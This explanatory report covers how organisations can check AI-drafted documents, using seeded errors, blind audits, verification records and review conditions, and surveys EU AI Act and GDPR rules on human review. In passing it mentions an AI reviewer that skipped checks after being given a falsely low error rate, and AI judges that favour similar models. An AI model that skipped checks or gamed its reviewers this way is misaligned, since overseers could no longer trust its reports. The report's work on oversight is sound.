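If Ruth takes three minutes to compare a figure with its source and one more to record the check, she needs two hours for the report's 30 figures. The form should also have a space for anything missing from the report, because entries about figures won't reveal omissions.

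Software can help to find the claims that need checking. Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Chat*, built this into InkSync, an editor in which GPT-4 suggests changes to a text. It has three stages:

1. Warn. GPT-4 labels each edit it suggests according to whether the edit adds information that isn't yet in the document. If it does, the author sees a warning that the information is unverified.
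2. Verify. The author can ask for a list of web searches, look up the facts, and mark the edit "Verified", "Incorrect" or "Not Sure".
3. Audit. Later, the author or somebody else opens a read-only view that highlights all the AI text still in the document, with new information in its own colour. They check each passage and give it one of the same labels.

To issue the warning, the AI only has to recognise whether a statement is new, not judge whether it is true. The researchers labelled 200 edits by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5 per cent of them. But the warning would have helped little with the bus report's 600-word summary, because all of it was new. The audit view would have been more useful to Ruth, because it would have shown her which passages of the 4,000-word report came from the assistant.

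To test the three stages, the researchers had 35 people adapt a travel agency's emails, and instructed GPT-4 to include subtle factual errors in about half of its replies. Participants kept out 23.4 per cent of the wrong suggestions without the first two stages and 43.5 per cent with them. When somebody also audited the finished email, the share of wrong suggestions that people either kept out or marked as incorrect reached 73 per cent. The task without these stages appears to have come first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

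A verification took 44 seconds on average, but participants had only five minutes per email and verified about two of the six suggestions they received. In 6 per cent of verifications, they opened none of the suggested searches. They may have looked elsewhere or chosen a label without looking anything up. The label "Verified" would be the same in both cases, so a record should also include the source and the finding.

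### Proposals for a standard record

Andreas Ehstand, an independent researcher, proposes a record of this kind in *Options for Verifying AI-Drafted Defense Acquisition Documents* (Divergent Options, 2026). In his invented example, a supplier's contract allows delivery dates to move "only with written approval of the contracting authority", but an AI summarizes this as "may be adjusted". A reviewer signs the summary, and months later nobody can show whether anyone looked at the missing condition.

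Ehstand's record would separate acts that a signature combines: seeing a particular version, checking a named property against a named source, choosing between alternatives, and releasing the document under a stated authority. A reviewer who checked nothing would enter "observed only". Ehstand acknowledges that the record alone can't establish that the checks took place or worked.

The terms come from an Internet-Draft that Ehstand submitted in September 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is one person's proposal, and the IETF has not adopted or endorsed it. Other individual drafts cover related topics. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a way for AI agents to refer decisions to people. *Human-Authorization Binding* (Schrock, 2026) refers to existing evidence of a person's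 authorisation instead of defining a new format for it. Schrock's draft carries the IETF's standard notice that such documents expire within six months and should be cited only as "work in progress".

Outside the IETF, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Notation for the Human-Agent Symphony* presents CHAP, a protocol that records approvals, overrides and handovers between people and AI agents so that others can replay and verify them. With CHAP, the consultancy could document Ruth's approval more reliably, but she would still need to write down what she had compared with what. Agreement on a common format is probably not close. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants at the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco were still discussing how to identify AI agents and trace what people delegate to them. For now, the consultancy would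 have to design its own form.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who reads an AI's answer first may adopt it without noticing. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argued that people who review automated decisions should be able to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output (reported in Crick, *Human rights in the loop*, 2026). If reviewers record their own view before reading the AI's answer, an auditor can later compare the two.

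DOCUEVAL, a tool for evaluating documents such as grant proposals and research papers, has the reviewer complete an evaluation before seeing the AI's (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025). The program then shows the two side by side and highlights where they differ. For each criterion, the AI gives its reasons, with excerpts from the document and links to the relevant policy or guideline. The reviewer can mark faulty reasoning and explain what is wrong with it, and the program logs these comments.

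An auditor can learn from such a log how often the reviewer disagreed with the AI and who gave way, which an ordinary approval record doesn't show. If Ruth dropped her own view in every disagreement, the consultancy would have reason to ask why, although the AI might have been right each time.

DOCUEVAL's AI judges a text that somebody else wrote, but Ruth's assistant wrote the summary she has to judge. She can't form a view of the summary before reading it, and writing her own would take most of the time the assistant had saved. The consultancy could still apply the same idea to single facts. The software would open the cited study, ask Ruth what saving it reports, and show her the assistant's sentence only after she had answered. She would enter 14 and then see that the assistant had written 40.

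Her answer would be strong evidence that she had consulted the study, even for figures the assistant got right, provided she hadn't already seen the draft. That is hard to ensure if Ines emails the draft round on Tuesday. Each figure would take about three minutes, so Ruth would probably do this only for the few that the council's decision depends on. She could also type a careless guess and correct it once she saw the assistant's sentence, so the software should keep her first answer.

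Zhang, Lu and Zhu demonstrate DOCUEVAL on a simulated review of one research paper and report no test with real reviewers. Experiments by Buçinca and colleagues provide better evidence for the principle. People in those experiments relied less on an AI when they had to form a judgement before seeing its answer. Ghanem (2026) cites the experiments in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, and hypothesises that reviewers who see the AI's verdict first will miss more of the mistakes that the AI itself tends to make. Ghanem says this still needs testing.

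### Planting errors

The consultancy can find out whether Ruth catches mistakes by planting some. A *seeded error* is a known mistake that somebody puts in a draft to see whether the reviewer finds it. The test would run as follows:

1. An organiser, who can be anyone but Ruth, plants 20 errors in AI drafts over several months, and keeps a list of them where Ruth can't see it.
2. Ruth reviews these drafts in the usual way, mixed with drafts that contain no planted errors.
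3. The organiser counts the planted errors she found, and also the correct statements she wrongly changed. Without the second count, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.
4. The organiser removes the remaining errors before the reports go to clients.

Suppose Ruth finds 14 of the 20 errors, a catch rate of 70 per cent. With so few errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, running from roughly 46 to 88 per cent. The consultancy can conclude that Ruth doesn't approve everything unread, but not that she catches at least half of such errors. If she found 70 out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 60 and 79 per cent. The calculation assumes that she has the same chance of finding each error, independently of the others. If all 20 errors were in a single report that she read on a bad afternoon, the result would be much weaker evidence about her usual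 work.

Unlike edit counts, seeded errors remain informative as AI drafts improve, because the consultancy knows that a seeded draft contains an error. If a careful reviewer would catch 80 per cent of such errors and a nominal reviewer would catch none, two misses in a row are 25 times as likely from the nominal reviewer.

Catch rates and approval rates can give very different impressions of the same reviewers. According to *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software company Unless, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approved 97 per cent of the program's requests for permission. Human review caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89 per cent. Careful reviewers might well have approved 97 per cent of the requests if almost all were harmless, but they would not have let most of the dangerous commands through. These were quick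 decisions about single commands, so the percentages don't apply to somebody reading a report.

#### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

A catch rate applies only to the kind of error in the test. People in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught confused digits far more often than errors they could find only by applying the rules, so a test that plants only swapped digits will overstate how well reviewers check. Copying mistakes that the assistant has made before is better. Laban and colleagues did something similar when they gave GPT-4 examples of serious errors from their first study to imitate. The organiser should also delete a few things that belong in the report, to test whether Ruth notices omissions.

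Ghanem proposes a way to measure how far the two kinds of error differ, which is to divide the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by the miss rate on errors that somebody planted independently:

ρ = (miss rate on the AI's own errors) / (miss rate on seeded errors)

Ruth missed six of the 20 seeded errors, or 30 per cent. Suppose a thorough audit later finds that the assistant had made 20 errors of its own in 200 drafts, and that Ruth had missed 12 of them, or 60 per cent. The ratio of the second miss rate to the first is 2. From the seeded test, the consultancy would have expected errors to escape in 3 per cent of drafts (10 per cent with an error, times 30 per cent missed), but they escaped in 6 per cent.

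Ghanem interprets a ratio above 1 as a sign that the reviewer shares the AI's blind spots. Ruth, for instance, may too readily believe plausible, confident prose. But the ratio would also exceed 1 if the organiser had planted errors that were too easy to spot, and we can't tell from the ratio alone which explanation is right. Either way, the 70 per cent would overstate how well she catches the assistant's real mistakes.

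#### Trust and removal

If Ruth learns about the test only afterwards, she may feel tricked by her colleagues. The consultancy can avoid this by announcing that some drafts will contain planted errors, without saying which. People who expect errors probably look harder for them, so reviewers are likely to catch more during an announced month-long test than they normally would. If the consultancy plants errors all year, the extra alertness becomes part of normal reviewing, which is one reason Ghanem recommends seeding. Ruth may also start to take every odd figure for a test and stop asking how it got into the draft.

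The organiser needs to remove the errors as carefully as they planted them. When Ruth has finished, six of the 20 are still in the reports, and a client could act on any of them. The organiser can't send out the original drafts instead, because those lack Ruth's corrections. Software should block delivery until the organiser has restored each passage on the list and a second person has confirmed the changes.

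If Ruth can use the edit history to compare the draft with an earlier version, she can find every planted error without reading the report, so the organiser has to plant them before the draft enters the shared editor. The list of planted errors should go into the log after the review. Otherwise, an auditor might later blame the assistant for a mistake the consultancy made on purpose. A firm that can't accept any risk of a planted error reaching a client could use copies of old reports instead, but the reviewers would then know it was a test.

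### Having somebody else repeat the check

Seeded errors test the reviewer, but the council cares more about how many of the reports it receives are wrong. To estimate that, the consultancy can pick approved reports at random and have a second person check them against their sources. It should pick them only after Ruth has approved them, so that she can't take special care with the sample. The second reviewer shouldn't see her notes, since they might steer attention to the passages she had already checked. Lijo recommends the same kind of blind audit and defines a defect as anything the person who ordered the work would send back.

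If the audits find no errors, the consultancy still needs a lot of them before it can claim a low error rate. Let q be the share of approved reports that contain an error. The chance that k randomly chosen reports are all clean is (1 − q)^k. To be 95 per cent confident that the true share is below q, the consultancy needs enough clean audits to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

k ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

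The approximation works because ln 20 is almost exactly 3, and −ln(1 − q) is close to q when q is small.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean audits needed | Time at one audit a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 7 months |
| 5% | 59 | 1.1 years |
| 2% | 149 | 2.9 years |
| 1% | 299 | 5.8 years |
| 0.85% | 352 | 6.8 years |

The last row uses the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile in Lijo's example. At two hours each, 352 audits would take 704 hours. Over nearly seven years, the consultancy would also replace its AI model several times, and results from an old model are weak evidence about a new one. The rule applies only if no audit finds an error. If one of the 352 did, the consultancy could claim only that the rate was below about 1.3 per cent.

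It could reach 352 much faster by auditing individual figures, since 12 reports like Ruth's contain 360 of them. But it would then show only that fewer than 0.85 per cent of figures are wrong, so as many as 23 per cent of reports with 30 figures each could still contain an error. Figures in the same report also tend to be wrong together, for instance when they come from the same misread table, so 352 figures from 12 reports are weaker evidence than 352 from separate reports.

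Random audits are much better at revealing a serious problem than at proving that there isn't one. If 30 per cent of approved reports contained an error, ten audits would have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one. A small firm can manage ten audits. If they turn up two or three bad reports, the firm doesn't need a precise estimate to know that its reviews aren't working.

These numbers hold only if the second reviewer finds every error. If that person finds only 80 per cent of them, 352 clean audits show that the rate is below 1.06 per cent, not 0.85. The limit is higher still if the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors. For example, two transport consultants who learned the subject from the same textbooks may both accept a wrong assumption about battery life.

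An AI could do the second review, which would make large samples practical. But Ghanem cites research in which different models' errors became more alike as the models grew more capable, and in which AI judges favoured models similar to themselves. Another company's model may also make the same errors, because companies train their models on overlapping data. Ghanem therefore prefers conventional programs wherever they can do the job. A program that looks for the number 40 on the cited page doesn't rely on a language model's judgment of what is plausible, though it can't assess the quality of the study.

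Organisations can check some documents more closely than others. In one of Ehstand's two options, an independent reviewer would check against their sources only the passages with the most serious consequences, such as conditions, exceptions and delivery obligations. The reviewer would do this before signature for every high-value contract and a sample of the others. Errors elsewhere in the text would get no extra check, and a sample can miss a rare but serious omission.

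### Conditions for effective review

Ghanem combines several of these methods in a list of seven conditions for effective human review, with indicators that should show whether an organisation meets them.

| Condition | Requirement | Indicator | Support that Ghanem cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer can do the task without AI and practises regularly | Share of seeded errors caught without AI help | An argument, some 40 years old, that automation erodes skills |
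| Time | The reviewer has more time than a competent person needs | Median review time compared with time available; length of the queue | None specific |
| Information | Evidence, origin and the AI's uncertainty are at hand | Missing fields in decision records | None specific |
| Judgement before verdict | The reviewer records a judgement before seeing the AI's | Share of decisions with such a record; rate of disagreement | Experiments on over-reliance |
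| Vigilance | The reviewer encounters varying reliability and seeded errors | Catch rate over time; override rate compared with the AI's error rate | Research on complacency |
| Organisational independence | The reviewer is outside the team that builds or operates the AI | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest | A standard for verifying software |
| Authority to halt | The reviewer can stop the process before harm occurs | Time taken to stop it in drills | None specific |

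Nobody has field-tested this list as a whole. Ghanem's article is conceptual, contains no new experiment and concerns software security, so all seven indicators are only proposals for written reports. The conditions on judgement and vigilance have experimental support, but from other kinds of work. Ghanem also expects that when there is a lot to review, auditing a sample catches more errors than having a person approve every item, if the AI acts within set limits and people can undo its mistakes. This hypothesis is also untested, and it matters to a firm that produces 12 reports a week and can properly review five.

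When errors are rare, even a careful reviewer may find nothing to correct in 50 drafts, so an absence of overrides doesn't always show a failure to review. Ghanem writes that somebody who never overrides an AI with a measurable error rate isn't reviewing. That rule makes sense for someone who handles thousands of items, but it would be unfair to Ruth.

The other indicators would have revealed weaknesses at the consultancy before the council found the 40 per cent figure. Ruth heads the team that used the assistant to write the report, so she isn't independent of it. The consultancy could also have tested her authority to halt by having her send back a report an hour before its deadline. If the director had delivered it anyway, the test would have shown that her approval was a formality.

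### Empty forms

Someone who clicks "approve" without reading can just as easily type "checked" without checking. Ehstand lists this among the risks, as a "box-ticking ritual". In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) raise a deeper problem, that prolonged use of AI wears down the skills people need to oversee it. If Ruth has forgotten how to read a table of fleet costs, filling in a form honestly won't help her check it.

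The objection holds for tick-box forms. It is weaker if each entry must give a page number and the value Ruth found there, and a second reviewer looks up a few of the entries. If Ruth invents 15 of her 30 entries and the reviewer picks three at random, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of the three is invented. With tick boxes, the reviewer could only look for wrong figures in the report. The report contains one, so three random checks would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Even if the reviewer found it, Ruth could say that she had looked and missed it.

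However, Ruth could have an AI fill in the form. It could open all 30 studies and supply correct page numbers and values within minutes, and the second reviewer would find nothing wrong. The council might not mind, since the AI would have compared the figures with their sources. But the entries would no longer be evidence that a person had done so, so the form should state who or what made each comparison. The consultancy would also have to test the AI with seeded errors, because an AI reviewer can skip checks too, as Lijo's did after receiving a falsely low error rate.

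Forms also add to work that people already find tedious. Feit (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months. The tutors found the task repetitive and couldn't tell what their interventions achieved, and changes to the interface only partly helped. The consultancy could keep the form short by requiring entries only for the five or six claims the council will rely on most. It could also tell Ruth which of her corrections the second reviewer confirmed and which errors she missed, so she at least learns what her checking achieves.

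For the rest of the report, the reviewer should be free to enter "observed only". If managers send back every report that contains those words, reviewers will learn to write "checked" instead.

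## What counts as human review in law

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to label certain published texts that an AI has generated or altered. An organisation can omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A publisher that omits the label can therefore break the law if nobody checked the text.

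The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) give the most detailed account of this exception. They aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably follow them when deciding whether to impose a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms it is the lower of the two, so a consultancy with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000.

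### Which texts need a label

The rule applies to text that an organisation publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest. According to the European Commission, a text is published if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, even if they have to pay. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health, environmental protection, and economic or scientific developments that people may want to debate. An AI-generated newspaper summary of a town council's decision would need a label unless somebody had reviewed it. A fantasy novel wouldn't need one, nor would a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it.

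Much knowledge work falls outside the rule. The Commission excludes professional correspondence and anything an organisation publishes only on its internal network. Another of its examples is a consultant who uses AI to write advice for a client on complying with legislation. The bus report is similar, so the consultancy probably doesn't have to label it as long as only the council receives it, whether or not Ruth reviewed it before she clicked.

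If the council puts the report on its website, the text informs the public about public services and the environment, but it is less clear who would have to label it. The duty falls on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the AI system under its own authority, which here is the consultancy. A client that commissions work without deciding whether or how the contractor uses AI is not a deployer, and nor is anyone who only passes on other people's AI text. The council may therefore have no duty. The Commission expects deployers to take proportionate steps, such as through contracts, to make sure that a label reaches the eventual readers, but it gives no example of a client publishing a consultant's report. A consultancy that knows its client will publish would be wise to assume that the rule applies.

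The report that KPMG withdrew came out before August 2026, so it didn't need a label. A similar report published today would probably need one if an AI had written it and nobody had properly reviewed it.

### What the Commission accepts as review

The European Commission defines human review as the "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. These reviewers must at least check the facts. Editorial control, an alternative to human review, requires somebody such as an editor-in-chief to exercise real control over the text, with authority to approve, change or reject it for reasons of substance, including its accuracy and the quality of its sources.

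Together, the two definitions come close to what a substantive review requires, but a publisher has to meet only one of them. The definition of human review includes knowledge of the subject but not the power to reject the text, so an expert whose director ignores every objection might still satisfy it.

Checking spelling or grammar doesn't count as human review, and neither does cursory approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the substance. An editorial policy isn't enough by itself. Automated review doesn't count either, so a publisher can't avoid the label by having one AI check another's article and an editor correct the grammar. This holds even if the AI reviewer catches more mistakes than a person would, because the label is meant to tell readers where a text came from, not how far they can trust it.

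The exception requires a review, but the review doesn't have to catch every error. Ruth's click would not satisfy the Commission if she had only glanced at the headings. If she had compared all 30 figures with their sources and missed only the error in the 40 per cent figure, her click probably would be enough, and the consultancy could publish the report with that error and without a label.

The Commission doesn't say how many facts a reviewer has to check. Suppose Ruth checked the six claims that matter most to the council and entered "observed only" for the rest. That could be a sensible use of her time, but nobody can be sure it is enough for the exception until an authority or a court considers such a case.

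The exception also lapses if an AI makes a substantive change after the sign-off. The Commission mentions reformulating content as well as adding to it, so even asking an AI to "polish" a paragraph could end the exception if the meaning shifts. The consultancy would presumably have to review the text again, but the Commission says nothing here about changes made by people. If Karl rewrote the summary by hand on Wednesday evening, the exception might survive even though Ruth had never seen the new version. The Linux kernel's rule is stricter, because a "Reviewed-by" line lapses after any substantial change, whoever made it.

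Finally, a person, editorial board or company must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including its review. Readers must be able to find that party's identity and contact details easily, for instance in a website's terms or a magazine's imprint.

### What an edit history could prove

Suppose an authority asks the consultancy to justify leaving out the label, and the consultancy offers the report's edit history as evidence.

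| Condition | Could the edit history prove it? | Could it disprove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person examined the substance | No | Yes, if the text was too new for anyone to have read it |
| That person knew the subject | No | No |
| Somebody checked the facts | Almost, but only for facts that somebody corrected | Only if there was clearly no time to do so |
| The review went beyond spelling and a cursory approval | Often, if a person corrected the substance | No, a careful reviewer may find only spelling mistakes |
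| No AI changed the substance after the sign-off | Yes, if the published text is identical to the approved version | Yes, if it shows such a change |
| Somebody holds editorial responsibility | No | No |

To see how a text can be too new, suppose the assistant inserted the 600-word summary at 2.09 pm, Ruth approved the report at 2.10, and the consultancy published it at once. She wouldn't have had time to read the summary in the editor, and she couldn't claim to have read a copy the day before, because the summary didn't exist then. She could only say that she had read it somewhere else first, such as in a chat window.

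The edit history is most useful for detecting changes after the sign-off, especially if the approval entry contains a hash of the approved version. If the published text matches that hash, nothing done outside the editor can affect this condition. If it doesn't match, the authority has to look at who or what made the later changes, which the history may not show reliably.

The consultancy would need different evidence for the other conditions. It could use Ruth's qualifications and earlier work to show that she knows about buses, and its contracts and website to show editorial responsibility. The best evidence that she had checked the facts would be a record of what she compared with each source.

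### What the Code of Practice asks for

The European Commission (2026) published a Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content on 10 June. Independent experts wrote the code, which organisations can voluntarily sign to show how they comply with the labelling rules. By 18 November, 219 organisations had signed the section on labelling, including Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors (European Commission, 2026).

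A signatory that wants to use the exception must have a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. The policy must include the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and an overview of the procedures and staff devoted to review. It can build on existing procedures and should suit the organisation's size. The signatory must also publish contact details for the responsible person or function. It doesn't have to document the review of any individual text, though it may record more.

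Earlier drafts would have required more detailed records. The first, in December 2025, would have required logs to name the reviewer and give the date of approval, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *EU AI Act* (2025). The second dropped the requirements for the date of review, the approval reference and the file identifiers, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026). *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, confirms that signatories to the final version need not record individual reviews.

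For a single text, little was lost, because an entry with a name and a date shows no more than Ruth's click does. Across many texts, such entries could have shown whether an editor had time to read them all. If one editor had approved 400 articles of 800 words in a day, an authority could have worked out that reading them would take an average adult about 22 hours. The final Code doesn't require signatories to keep the records needed for that calculation.

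A policy alone doesn't count as review under the guidelines, yet a policy is most of what the Code requires a signatory to keep. A publisher could therefore comply with the Code and still have only a general review procedure to show an authority that asks whether anybody reviewed a particular article. The authority could still investigate, because signing the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, but it would have to rely on interviews, emails or whatever else the publisher happened to keep.

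Organisations that don't sign the Code have to show by other adequate means that they comply. The guidelines suggest that they compare their measures with the Code's, and warn that they may receive more requests for information. For a small consultancy that rarely publishes anything, a few good records of its reviews might be simpler than a formal policy and would be better evidence.

#### Media organisations

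News organisations get more freedom in how they qualify for the exception. A media service provider that is already subject to editorial standards and to media regulation or self-regulation can rely on its existing review procedures and professional standards. This category of provider comes from the European Media Freedom Act, an EU law on media independence (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The Code also protects editorial independence and information about journalists' sources, which detailed review records could expose.

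This arrangement avoids duplicate paperwork at newspapers whose editors already check facts. But it also makes the protection for readers depend on how well those editors do their jobs when AI increases the number of articles. An established review procedure can become a formality even if its written rules stay the same.

#### Whether a signature is enough in practice

The Commission explicitly rejects cursory approval as human review, so Stan (2026) overstates the law in arguing, in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, that a publisher can run a wholly AI-written article without a label as long as a named person signs it off. Some publishers may still get away with this, because readers can't see whether a review took place and authorities may find no record of one.

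Technical marks in AI text could help authorities find articles to investigate. The AI Act separately requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it. Anthropic began marking Claude's text in August with a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. As Stan points out, the watermark also appears in text that Claude has only proofread or translated, and it may be missing from short or heavily paraphrased passages. At the time, Anthropic had not released a detector. Even a perfect detector would show only that an AI had processed the text, not whether an editor had checked the result.

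### Logging and oversight in high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which concern the system and its use more than any particular text. Whether a system is classed as high-risk depends on what it is for. The list includes tools for selecting job applicants, evaluating staff, marking students' work, assessing creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits, and helping judges to research and interpret the law. An assistant that drafts a report on buses isn't on the list, but the consultancy could come under these rules if it had an AI judge Ines's performance from her prompts.

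Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the amended Act, contains the three main articles:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The purpose is to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works.
- Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
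- Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A retention period of 180 days, Microsoft's default for Copilot audit logs, would fall a few days short.

Article 26's requirements for overseers resemble the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out. Authority corresponds to causal power, and competence and training contribute to epistemic access. The article doesn't mention time, although "support" could reasonably include it. The article also can't ensure that an overseer wants to do the job well.

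These articles don't generally require a person to examine each output, and Article 12 doesn't generally require a log of what reviewers did. A system that logged every recommendation and fault could comply with Article 12 even if it recorded nothing about how carefully anyone considered them. The clearest exception is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces from a distance. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them. EU or national law can waive the second verification for police, migration, border control and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

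None of the three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's timeline (FPF, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as toys and lifts. The amendment did not postpone the labelling rule in Article 50(4), so the AI Act's test of human review for AI-written news articles applies sooner than its test for AI that rejects job applicants.

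### Meaningful involvement in decisions about people

Job applicants already have some protection under the General Data Protection Regulation. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions, such as the refusal of a loan, that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but the organisation must then usually let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

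An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, human involvement has to be meaningful, not just a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also expect an organisation that assesses the risks of such a system to record how far people are involved and at what stage.

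Unlike the Commission's definition of human review for published text, this test requires a reviewer to have both knowledge and the power to say no. If it had applied to Cigna's doctors, their average of 1.2 seconds per claim would have been very hard to defend.

In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA only supplied the scores, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The score can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a loan officer formally makes the final decision. That depends on how much the officer relies on the score, which a signature on the refusal letter doesn't show.
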